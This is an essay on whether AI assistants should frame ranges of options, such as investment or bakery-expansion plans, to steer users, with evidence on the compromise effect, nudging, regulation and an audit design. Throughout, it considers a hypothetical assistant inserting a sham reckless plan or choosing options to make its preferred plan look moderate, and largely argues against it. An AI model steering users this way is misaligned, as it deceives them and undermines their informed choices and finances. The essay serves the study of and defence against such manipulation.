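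When the set included an extreme option, the twins matched their human counterparts' choices 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But a simulation can predict most individual choices correctly and still be wrong about how those choices change when the set does. The twins' advantage over ordinary methods was also small. Across the larger studies, a conventional statistical model trained on about 75 real answers predicted individual responses just as accurately.

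A planned study, *Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?*, will compare the size of each context effect in people and in models given the same choices, and will repeat the test as new models appear. It has not yet collected any data. For now, simulated users may help a company find confusing wording before it recruits anyone, but the company must test real people to measure how far a three-option display shifts their choices.

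## Should assistants use range framing to steer users toward safer plans?

Suppose someone with $40,000 in a savings account asks an assistant how to invest it. The assistant judges that a mixed fund, half in stocks and half in bonds, would suit her. It could offer her two plans, keeping the savings account or buying the mixed fund. Or it could add a reckless third plan, borrowing another $40,000 and putting everything into one small company's shares. The mixed fund would then be the middle option, and the compromise effect might lead her to choose it. Is it acceptable for the assistant to include a plan it doesn't want her to pick, if it does so for her own good?

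### A reckless plan can push the wrong way

In this example, the mixed fund draws people mainly from the savings account, so adding the reckless plan leads people to take more risk, even if the risk is sensible. Now suppose the list has only the mixed fund and an all-stock fund. The saver is tempted by the all-stock fund, but the assistant would prefer her to choose the mixed fund. Adding the reckless plan puts the all-stock fund in the middle.

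Benartzi and Thaler's experiment with retirement savers suggests that adding a riskier option to steer people toward a safer plan would backfire. More savers preferred the riskier of two investments when the menu also had an even riskier one, and fewer did when it had an even safer one. To steer people toward the safer of two plans, an assistant should therefore add an even safer one. For this saver, that is the savings account, which belongs on the list anyway.

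Offering a reckless plan can steer the saver away from the all-stock fund and toward the mixed fund if the reckless plan replaces the all-stock fund. She then sees the savings account, the mixed fund and the reckless plan, and can't choose the all-stock fund unless she thinks to ask for it.

### Why is each plan on the list?

An assistant can choose a range of options based on their relevance to the user. It might offer the savings account, the mixed fund and the all-stock fund because people in the saver's position have good reasons to consider each.

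An assistant can also choose real plans to favour a target. Suppose it swaps the all-stock fund for a fund that invests only in small technology companies. Some people sensibly hold such funds, but the assistant includes this one because it makes the mixed fund look moderate.

Or the assistant can invent a sham extreme, such as borrowing $40,000 to buy one company's shares. It wouldn't recommend this plan to anyone like her and includes it only for her to reject.

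An assistant could offer the same list because it wants to show relevant plans or because it wants to favour one of them, so we can't tell its reason from the list alone. One test is whether the assistant would still include a plan if doing so didn't affect the choice among the others. It would still include the all-stock fund, but not the sham extreme.

The assistant could also mention a reckless plan honestly, by warning the saver that some people borrow to buy shares in a single company and lose everything. The warning might still make the mixed fund look more moderate, as unavailable batteries influenced Simonson's students, but it wouldn't mislead her about which plans the assistant takes seriously.

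### The case for steering

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, give the best-known defence of this kind of influence. They argue that people often have ill-formed preferences, and that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably affect what they choose. Some paternalism is therefore unavoidable, and whoever designs the choice should steer people toward what is good for them without taking away their freedom to choose. In their example, a cafeteria director finds that the order of the food affects what customers eat. She has to put the food in some order, and it would be odd to choose one that makes customers worse off.

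An assistant is in a similar position because any list of plans must have a boldest one. But it doesn't have to choose that plan for its effect on how users see the others. Having to show some range doesn't justify every reason for choosing a particular range, and it doesn't justify including a sham extreme at all, because the assistant could leave it out.

A defender could reply that relevance alone rarely determines which options to show. Dozens of funds might be relevant to the saver, and the assistant can show only a few. When several ranges would inform her equally well, choosing the one most likely to lead to a good decision seems reasonable, and better than choosing at random. This is a good argument for picking the range that favours a target option when the ranges are equally informative, but it doesn't justify showing her a less informative one.

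Another argument is that the saver keeps every option, but this is true only when the assistant adds a plan without removing one. Using a reckless plan to steer her away from the all-stock fund requires replacing one of the existing plans. She can ask for more plans, which is easier in a chat than in a shop, but she has little reason to if she assumes the assistant has already shown her the sensible ones.

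The case for steering is more persuasive when a mistake would be costly or irreversible. Someone who loses her savings at 60 may not have time to rebuild them. In a later defence of paternalism based on lectures at Yale, Sunstein argues that objections to it are plausible but too abstract, because they depend on facts that may not hold in a given case. An objection based on autonomy alone may seem fussy if a small influence could prevent a disaster.

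High stakes also make a sham extreme more dangerous, because some people may choose it. Suppose that showing 1,000 savers the reckless plan leads 100 of them to move from the savings account to the mixed fund, and each gains $500, for a total of $50,000. If those who choose the reckless plan lose an average of $20,000 each, three of them would be enough to outweigh the gains, and 1% of the savers would lose $200,000 in total.

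The danger is even clearer in medicine. If someone asks how to come off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, an assistant could make a slow taper look moderate by also listing a plan to stop tonight. But stopping suddenly after long use can cause seizures, so the assistant should mention that plan only to warn against it.

Finally, steering may do less harm to someone who has no firm preference. If the saver doesn't know how much risk she wants, the assistant isn't overriding a settled wish, and a middle plan may be a reasonable place to start. But it is also harder to show that she would want the mixed fund on reflection. The assistant would have to rely on facts about her situation, such as when she will need the money, and it could ask her for those instead of guessing.

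### Is it manipulation?

Many medical ethicists believe that manipulation makes a person's consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. They agree much less about which kinds of influence are manipulative. A prominent disputed example is the nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that influences people without banning options or significantly changing their costs. Philosophers have variously described manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them.

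Range framing puts little pressure on the saver and need not bypass her reason. She can compare the three plans carefully and give sensible grounds for choosing the mixed fund. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well, but warns that this lets a designer rely on people to guide themselves toward the designer's ends.

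Including a sham extreme comes closest to trickery. When the assistant lists the reckless plan beside the others, it implies that the plan is a serious option for someone in the saver's position. If she treats the range as honest advice, as people often have reason to do, she will form a false belief about what counts as moderate risk.

The deception can harm her even if it leads her to a better plan. She asked for advice partly so that she could judge the risks herself. She may use the same false idea of moderation next year, when she decides how to invest an inheritance without the assistant. She would also have less reason to trust the assistant's later lists if she found out.

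Choosing real plans to favour a target plan is harder to judge. If the saver knows that the technology fund is unusually risky, she may not form any false belief. Some philosophers would still object that the assistant chose the fund to influence her rather than to help her see what matters. Others would regard this as ordinary good advice, since human advisers also pick examples that make a point clearer. The practice is most troubling when the assistant leaves out a relevant plan to steer her choice.

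### Would users notice?

Consumers sometimes recognize a crude attempt to steer them. In *Social inferences from choice context*, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024) showed 552 Americans a letter from a fictional internet provider. Some saw two plans. Others saw a third as well, which was either a decoy that was slower and more expensive than one of the original two, or a plan that was faster and more expensive than both. Participants rated their distrust of the provider from 1 to 11.

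| Plans in the letter | Average distrust |
|---|---|
| Two plans | 4.46 |
| Two plans and an inferior decoy | 6.22 |
| Two plans and a sensible extreme | 4.17 |

The decoy made people suspicious, but the extreme plan did not. This is reassuring if the extreme plan is there because some customers want it, but it also suggests that an assistant could use a plausible extreme option to steer people without making them suspicious.

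In another experiment, with 797 people, Bogard and colleagues added a plan that was barely faster but cost much more. Average trust, on a scale from −7 to 7, was 0.24, compared with 1.09 when people saw only two plans and −1.49 when the added plan was a plainly inferior decoy. Adding an extreme option that is obviously poor value therefore reduces trust somewhat, but much less than adding a decoy does. Someone choosing the options carefully could avoid most of that loss by making the extreme plan look reasonable.

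A good reputation may also protect whoever composes the options from suspicion. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Common Marketing Nudge Can Foster Consumer Distrust* reports that in a retirement-saving experiment by the same researchers, only 37% of people chose an investment firm that offered a decoy over one that didn't. The share was 47% among people who had learned that both firms had excellent trust ratings. Someone who already trusts her assistant may be similarly forgiving, so we can't rely on her suspicion to protect her.

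### Whose idea of safe?

The assistant may also be wrong about what is safe for the saver. The mixed fund looks prudent for someone who can leave her money alone for ten years, but not for someone who needs it for surgery next spring. Suppose moving from the savings account to the mixed fund earns a saver $500 if the fund suits her and loses her $1,500 if it doesn't. Steering then helps on average only if the fund suits more than 75% of the people the assistant moves.

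A defender can reply that range framing will mostly move people who have no strong reason to choose a different option. A saver who knows she needs the money next spring will probably keep it in the savings account whatever else is on the list. This makes the assistant's errors less harmful, but it doesn't protect someone who hasn't thought about when she will need the money.

The same method works for vendors. *Decoy offers and consumer choice*, a report by the British consumer organization Which?, describes an experiment with 4,036 broadband customers. They chose between pairs of packages, then chose again from a larger set that included a decoy, and 17% switched to a package that would cost them £36 to £120 more a year. But nobody made the second choice without a decoy, so some of them might have switched anyway. The experiment tested the attraction effect, but Which? also counts an overpriced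 extreme option as a decoy.

Vendors' misuse of range framing doesn't prove that a well-meaning assistant is wrong to use it, just as fraudulent adverts don't make all advertising wrong. But the saver can't tell from the list whether the assistant is protecting her or selling her something. A rule against sham extremes is also easier to check than one that allows them when the assistant means well.

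### How much good would it do?

The case for steering depends partly on whether it works, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Later that year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, allowing for the possibility that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, and their estimate fell to 0.04. Another team's reanalysis also put the average close to zero.

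Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that averaging such different interventions is meaningless. The data included changes to cafeteria portions, which have little in common with a list of investment plans. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues acknowledged that this variation was important but defended their analysis.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains why an average near zero doesn't mean that every nudge fails. Of the measured effects, 91% were positive. The statistical models assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an estimated centre near zero implies that many negative effects exist but went unpublished. The same data could also arise if most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire. The data alone can't show which explanation is right.

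Using a different method, Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition. That suggests some nudges work, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because the assistant doesn't know in advance whether its own list of plans will be one that works.

According to Replication Index, Maier's team found weak evidence of an average benefit for food, and results for the other five areas, including health and finance, leaned toward no average effect. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero after a correction for publication bias. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar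 conclusion about climate-related behaviour.

None of these averages measures the compromise effect, which has its own evidence, but they weaken any argument based on the benefits of nudging in general. If the reckless plan doesn't change the saver's choice, the assistant has misled her without helping her. A small effect would also reduce the harm from steering, but presenting a sham option would still be dishonest.

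### Would telling the user cure the problem?

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. This principle suggests that an assistant should be willing to tell the saver why each plan is on the list. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark" and doubted that they would still work if people were told about them so openly.

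Experiments mostly contradict him. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications in which some people read a message about the nudge and others didn't. Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared under two corrections for publication bias, though it grew under a third. It also disappeared in the studies that included a group with no nudge. Still, disclosure showed no sign of making nudges less effective on average.

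Even serious decisions can follow this pattern. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The default answers still influenced people after the researchers disclosed the defaults and let them revise their decisions.

In some experiments, however, disclosing a nudge weakened it. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes one in which disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another, disclosure led people to choose fewer luxury features for an apartment, but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. People may resist a nudge more when they think it serves someone else's interests.

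Disclosure may also have little effect because people don't take it in. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple question about what they had been told. In two experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option when there was no disclosure, and nearly 60% did when there was one. A disclosure can also itself be a nudge, for example if it asks people to help the researchers.

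These results are weak evidence about range framing, because 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues analysed involved defaults. People can accept a disclosed default because they see it as a recommendation. But once the assistant says that it added the reckless plan to make the mixed fund look moderate, the plan no longer passes for a serious option.

Disclosure can therefore remove the deception, though perhaps not all of the influence. It also does little good if the saver doesn't read or understand it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the UK's competition authority similarly thinks more transparency won't always be enough to prevent harm in online shopping.

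If the assistant is willing to explain all this, it may as well recommend the mixed fund and give its reasons, including any worries about the saver. Greubel's experiment with chatbots that promoted funds suggests that an open recommendation may also be more effective. An assistant should therefore choose plans for their relevance, favour a target only when that doesn't make the range less informative, and never use a sham extreme.

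### What do the rules cover?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the person also makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

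Adding a sham extreme option could count as a deceptive technique, but steering a saver toward a suitable mixed fund wouldn't normally cause significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply if an operator uses the same tactic to sell her a fund that could wipe out her savings.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, so a private conversation with a stand-alone assistant doesn't clearly qualify, though an assistant inside an online marketplace might. The article also excludes practices already covered by EU data protection law or the directive on unfair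 commercial practices, and that directive would apply to many sales. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024) notes that a review of EU consumer law could lead to a new Digital Fairness Act.

British law doesn't specifically ban decoys. The consumer group Which? says enforcers would have to rely on general rules against misleading or unprofessional conduct, which could be difficult. It suggests banning plainly inferior decoys, but warns that firms could switch to options that are merely poor value. In *Online choice architecture*, a 2022 discussion paper, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority lists decoys among practices that researchers usually or always consider harmful, but says the paper isn't a statement of the law.

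AI developers' own policies are broader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Claude should not create false impressions, even through true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. It should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. If it is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something is wrong. Operators can't instruct Claude to manipulate users against the users' interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, says that an assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis.

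These rules all allow an assistant to choose a range because it is relevant. The table shows how the rules seem to apply to the other two practices.

| Rule | Real plans chosen to favour a target | Sham extreme |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if manipulative or deceptive, and likely to cause significant harm | Only if likely to cause significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Possibly, on an online platform | Probably, on an online platform, unless other EU law covers it |
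| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if the range creates a false impression | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, if it serves the assistant's own agenda | Probably, though the text is less explicit about steering for the user's benefit |

The developers' policies come closest to a clear ban on sham extremes, but they describe how models should behave and don't guarantee that models will comply. They are also hard to enforce from outside, because a regulator would need the operator's instructions, or many lists of options written for similar people, to show why the assistant included a reckless plan.

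## Which designs reduce steering toward the middle?

Even an assistant that never uses a sham extreme option has to put some plan in the middle. Its designers can still weaken the pull of the middle by changing what the assistant asks beforehand, how many plans it offers, how it lays them out and what it says about them. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on the compromise effect itself. For the others, the best evidence comes from studies of decoys and defaults.

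### Asking before showing

An assistant could ask a user about her limits and priorities before proposing plans, then leave out any plan that breaks a limit. A bakery owner who has already decided to borrow no more than $80,000 has less need to treat a range of plans as a hint about how much to borrow.

Asking people how much each attribute matters isn't enough, since Simonson's students rated the attributes before choosing and still favoured the middle. Making people think about their reasons may help more. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar asked about 680 people to choose upgrades for an imaginary apartment. Some had to add the upgrades they wanted, and others had to remove the ones they didn't. Everyone read a note explaining the intention behind this default, but those who had to remove upgrades still ended up with 4.4 more than those who had to add them.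 The gap was 2.4 among people who first wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing didn't help, so the benefit probably didn't come from the extra time.

Thinking about features in advance may also protect people from decoys. In one experiment in Carlson and Bond's *Improving Preference Assessment* (2006), students chose a hotel for a beach holiday. Adding an inferior hotel raised the share of students choosing the hotel it resembled from 56% to 76%. Among students who had first listed the features that might influence them, the share rose only from 58% to 61%. With 169 students in four groups, the difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance. The paper also didn't test the compromise effect.

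Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, found that people who had earlier chosen the better option from a set with a decoy were less likely to pick a compromise later than people who had chosen the equivalent option from a pair. Shen and Liu suggest that the first choice helped people learn which attribute they preferred. But the decoy may have influenced that choice, so the preference people seemed to learn may have come partly from whoever composed the set.

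An assistant's questions could also reduce choices of the middle option for the wrong reason. Sela and Simonson (2025) propose in *The feeling of preference* that people choose the middle less often when they feel ready to express a preference. The questions might give the bakery owner that feeling without teaching her anything about what she wants. She would then choose a more extreme plan without having a better reason to.

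The form of the questions matters too. Valenzuela, Dhar and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Contingent Consumer Response to Self-Customization Procedures*, had 86 students put together travel insurance for a semester in Australia. The policy had three features with three levels each. Some students chose the level of each feature separately, and others chose from a list of all 27 possible policies. Of those who chose feature by feature, 41% ended up with the middle level on at least two features, compared with 18% of those who used the list. A smaller study in which 48 students bought a pen gave similar results (69% and 46%), though that difference could be due to chance.

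This is probably because each separate question is a small option set with its own middle. An assistant that asks whether the owner wants low, medium or high debt may create a compromise effect before it writes any plans. She probably wouldn't object, because people who chose feature by feature also found the task easier and were more satisfied with the result. An open question, such as how much she could lose without having to close her existing bakery, has no middle answer, but it takes longer to answer and some owners won't know.

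### Grouping by plan or by attribute

The best direct evidence on any remedy is about layout. People have to compare three options on the same attribute to notice that one lies between the other two, and some layouts make this comparison easier.

Cataldo and Cohen (2018), in *The comparison process as an account of variation in the attraction, compromise*, showed students sets of three apartments rated on size and location. Each rating appeared as a horizontal bar, with a fuller bar for a better rating. One layout stacked each apartment's two bars in a column, while the other stacked all three apartments' bars for each attribute. Bars are easiest to compare when stacked, so the first layout encouraged students to consider each apartment as a whole, and the second to compare apartments one attribute at a time. The analysis covered 436 students, who each used both layouts and saw every set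 in all six possible orders.

When the columns grouped the bars by attribute, an apartment's share was 4.7 points higher if the third apartment put it in the middle rather than its rival. When the columns grouped the bars by apartment, its share was 1.6 points lower by the same comparison. Both differences are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance. Cataldo and Cohen also reanalysed Noguchi and Stewart's eye-tracking data and found that the compromise effect weakened as people looked more within options and less across them.

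Chang and Liu (2008), in *Information format‐option characteristics compatibility and the compromise effect*, found that the middle option was most attractive in a grid, less attractive in a list organized by attribute and least attractive in a list organized by option. Three studies in *The effect of attribute-based and alternative-based processing on consumer choice in context* (2016) found that people chose the middle option more often when the display or the task encouraged them to compare the options one attribute at a time.

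The common comparison table, with a column for each plan and a row for each attribute, in practice groups information by attribute, because people can read across a row to compare every plan's cost. Cataldo and Cohen's layout that reversed the effect also had a column for each option, but it used bars, which may be harder to compare across a row than numbers. In a later experiment on laptops, a table of numbers with a column for each laptop still produced a large compromise effect. Giving each plan its own paragraph is therefore more likely to help than swapping a table's rows and columns, which probably won't.

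However, grouping by option strengthened the similarity effect. In Cataldo and Cohen's first layout, adding a near-copy of one apartment raised its rival's share by 4 points. Someone writing the options who could no longer promote the second shop by adding a bolder plan could instead weaken the market stall by adding a plan similar to it. Separate paragraphs also make it harder to compare three loan amounts, so the owner should still be able to ask for a table.

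Layout doesn't fully determine the direction of the compromise effect. Liu and Trueblood found a reversed effect with counting jobs when each job had its own box, and again when they used a table organized by attribute.

A stronger version of the same remedy is to show one plan at a time. Chang and Liu found that the middle option was less attractive when people saw the information separately instead of together. The assistant could ask the owner to check each plan against her limits before it shows her the next. But she will remember the earlier plans, so the first one may become the standard for the rest. Some figures are also hard to judge alone, such as the size of a $60,000 loan if she doesn't know what a second shop usually costs.

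### Showing where each plan falls

The compromise effect still occurred when Simonson's questionnaire showed people the whole range of options, which should help if they misread a narrow range as the whole range.

*Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) found that showing both attributes on the same scale worked better. In the first experiment, 299 people chose among laptops and washing machines. Some saw ordinary units, such as gigahertz for a laptop's speed and gigabytes for its memory, and others saw both attributes rated from 0 to 10. The second experiment, with 336 people, used only laptops and showed everyone the full range of both attributes. Some people saw the original values, and others saw percentages, with 0% for the worst possible value and 100% for the best. The table gives the middle option's average share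 relative to its rival, so 50% means no compromise effect.

| How the values appeared | First experiment | Second experiment, full range shown |
|---|---|---|
| Product features in different units | 65% | 58% |
| Two reviewers' scores on different scales | | 56% |
| Product features on a common scale | 48% | 47% |
| Two reviewers' scores on a common scale | 49% | 47% |

Replacing each value with its place in the range, as a percentage, removed the compromise effect, but stating the range below the table didn't. Hayes and colleagues think a common scale leads people to compare one attribute with another, such as a laptop's speed with its memory, which cancels out the comparisons that favour the middle. People may also have just added up each option's two percentages.

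An assistant could likewise describe a plan as 30% of the way from the safest realistic option to the riskiest. But Chernev found that an option with equal ratings across its attributes can look like the compromise wherever it is in the set. The assistant would also have to decide what counts as 100% risk for a bakery, whereas a laptop's memory has measurable limits. If the assistant sets 100% at ten new shops, opening three will seem mild even if the ten-shop plan isn't on the list. The scale should be based on something the owner can check, such as the debts of similar bakeries.

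Showing options on a graph may steer people toward the middle more than listing them in numbers. Four studies in *The influence of graphical versus numerical information representation modes on the compromise* (2017) found a stronger compromise effect when people saw graphs instead of numbers. Marking three plans as dots on a line would show the owner how much of the range they cover, but it would also make the middle one very easy to spot.

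### More plans, a slider or none of these

A longer list makes any one middle option less prominent. But *Seemingly More Extreme* finds that larger sets also lead people to choose more extreme options, in real choices as well as imaginary ones. The mix of options in a large set can weaken this tendency, so whoever picks them still has influence. If an assistant adds plans for six and ten shops to the original three plans, the three-shop plan moves from the bold end to the exact middle. Offering more plans informs the owner well, but it replaces a pull toward the middle with a pull toward the extremes.

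A continuous slider has no middle option, but it still has two ends and a midpoint. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a slider reduces the compromise effect. The anchoring studies suggest that the slider's ends would affect where people set it. Its starting position could also act as a default.

Sliders make the most sense when whoever presents the options doesn't choose the endpoints. A saver who doesn't borrow can put anywhere from 0% to 100% of her money in stocks, so a slider can show her every possible mix. A slider is less suitable for deciding how many shops a bakery should open, because the bakery can't open 1.7 shops and the slider would hide differences in working hours and staffing.

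Letting people decline every option weakened the compromise effect in the experiment by Dhar and Simonson that Lang cites. If people choose the middle because they can't decide, "none of these" gives them another way to deal with their indecision. It doesn't remove the effect completely, since Müller's students could refuse to buy and the medium brand still gained about 10 points.

A user loses little by declining every option in a chat, because the assistant can ask what was wrong and write new plans. Declining is riskier when waiting does harm. Someone choosing a treatment for an infection needs to know what will happen if she chooses nothing, so the assistant should describe that outcome as carefully as it describes the treatments.

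### Explaining and widening the range

An assistant could tell the owner that it stopped at three shops because a fourth would exceed her borrowing limit. This would correct the impression that three is the most any bakery would attempt, but she could still favor the middle plan because of how it compares with the others on the list.

Evidence from defaults suggests that explanations may do little to reduce steering. When Steffel and colleagues pooled four of their experiments, defaults had about the same effect with an explanation (1.29 standard deviations) as without one (1.16). In one experiment, a landlord explained how his default would influence tenants, either before or after the choice. People who heard this beforehand considered him more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again, but the default influenced them just as much. An assistant that explains its range of options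 could similarly gain trust without losing influence.

A language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it picked the range. The explanation is more useful if it cites something the owner can check, such as a limit she gave earlier.

Offering to widen the range lets the owner act on her doubts, but she may not take up the offer. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied 48 people working with the results of an AI agent's data analysis. They rarely considered on their own what else the agent could have done. Seeing a display of the paths the agent hadn't taken reduced their overreliance on its results. An assistant should therefore mention a plan beyond each end of the range instead of waiting for the owner to ask.

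Those extra plans could act as extremes, as the unavailable batteries did for Simonson's students. Mentioning one on each side at least avoids pushing the owner in a single direction. If the owner asks for something bolder, the assistant should also add it to the list and keep the market stall. Otherwise, each request would drop the safest plan and shift the middle toward bolder ones.

She could also get a second range from an accountant, or from figures on what similar bakeries have done. Either would be a better source than another chatbot, which may not be independent enough. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), the choices a generic AI agent made for people were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than the ones they made themselves. Two assistants could therefore offer her much the same plans, and she would learn little from their agreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines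 how advice from several AIs may pressure people to conform. Its participants record their own judgment before they see any advice, which is a sensible habit for the owner too.

Recent interface studies with AI-written alternatives don't seem to have tested whether any of these designs reduce the compromise effect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, had people compare three advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas and choose which adviser they would want to ask. It did not test whether a reply becomes more appealing when it is the moderate option.

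### Which remedies have the best evidence?

This ranking is by how well the evidence supports each remedy against the compromise effect, not by how useful the remedy is overall.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe plans separately instead of in a grid | Direct, and several papers agree | Near-copies gain influence |
| 2 | Put attributes on a common scale | Direct, from two experiments | The composer sets the scale |
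| 3 | Let users decline every plan | Direct but limited | Part of the effect remains |
| 4 | Ask about limits and priorities first | Mostly indirect, from defaults and decoys | Multiple-choice questions have their own middle |
| 5 | Show plans beyond the range | One small study of a related problem | The added plans act as extremes |
| 6 | Explain the end points | Indirect and discouraging | Trust rises but influence doesn't fall |
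| 7 | Use a slider | No direct test | The ends and starting point steer instead |
| 7 | Get a second range | No direct test | The second source copies the first |
| 9 | Offer more plans | Strong evidence of a shift toward extremes | One pull replaces another |
| 10 | State the full range | Direct evidence that it isn't enough | People still compare the plans on offer |

An assistant could easily combine several of these designs by asking an open question about limits, describing each plan in its own paragraph and making it easy to reject all the plans. Nobody has shown that the benefits are cumulative, and none of the direct evidence comes from plans written by AI.

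### Auditing an assistant

A company can run an experiment to test whether the range of options its assistant offers steers users. For each bakery owner who agrees to take part, the assistant writes four plans: A (the market stall), B (the second shop), C (three new shops), and D (ten new shops). Software then hides either A or D at random, so half the owners see {A, B, C} and half see {B, C, D}. Because the assistant writes all four plans first, the descriptions of B and C can't change to suit the set. The software should also randomize the order of the plans and leave out labels such as "moderate" and "recommended."

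The company then compares C's share among owners who chose either B or C. If that share is 50% in the first group and 60% in the second, ordinary competition is unlikely to explain the rise, because D should take most of its customers from C.

The number of usable choices needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The next bracket measures the random variation in the two shares, and the last is the size of the shift. Only choices of B or C are usable, so if a fifth of owners in each group choose the other plan, the company will need about 480 owners per group.

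Smaller shifts take far more people to detect. A move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 usable choices in each group, while a 25-point shift like the one Benartzi and Thaler found takes only about 55. If an audit with 385 per group finds no shift, there could still be one of a few points. Simulated users would be cheaper but a poor substitute for people, since *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that people responded less to prices, ratings, order and nudges than any of the models tested.

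This design measures the effect of replacing one extreme with another, which is usually larger than the effect of adding one. A third group that sees only B and C would show the effect of adding D. To test a remedy, the company would also assign it at random, for example by giving half of each group a table and the other half separate paragraphs. As with the proposed test of advisers, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 800 usable choices in each of the four groups.

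The audit shouldn't leave anyone with a worse choice than they would have had without it. Every plan should be one the assistant would seriously offer, and owners should see the hidden fourth plan before they commit. The company can record each owner's first choice, then reveal the hidden plan and let her change her mind.
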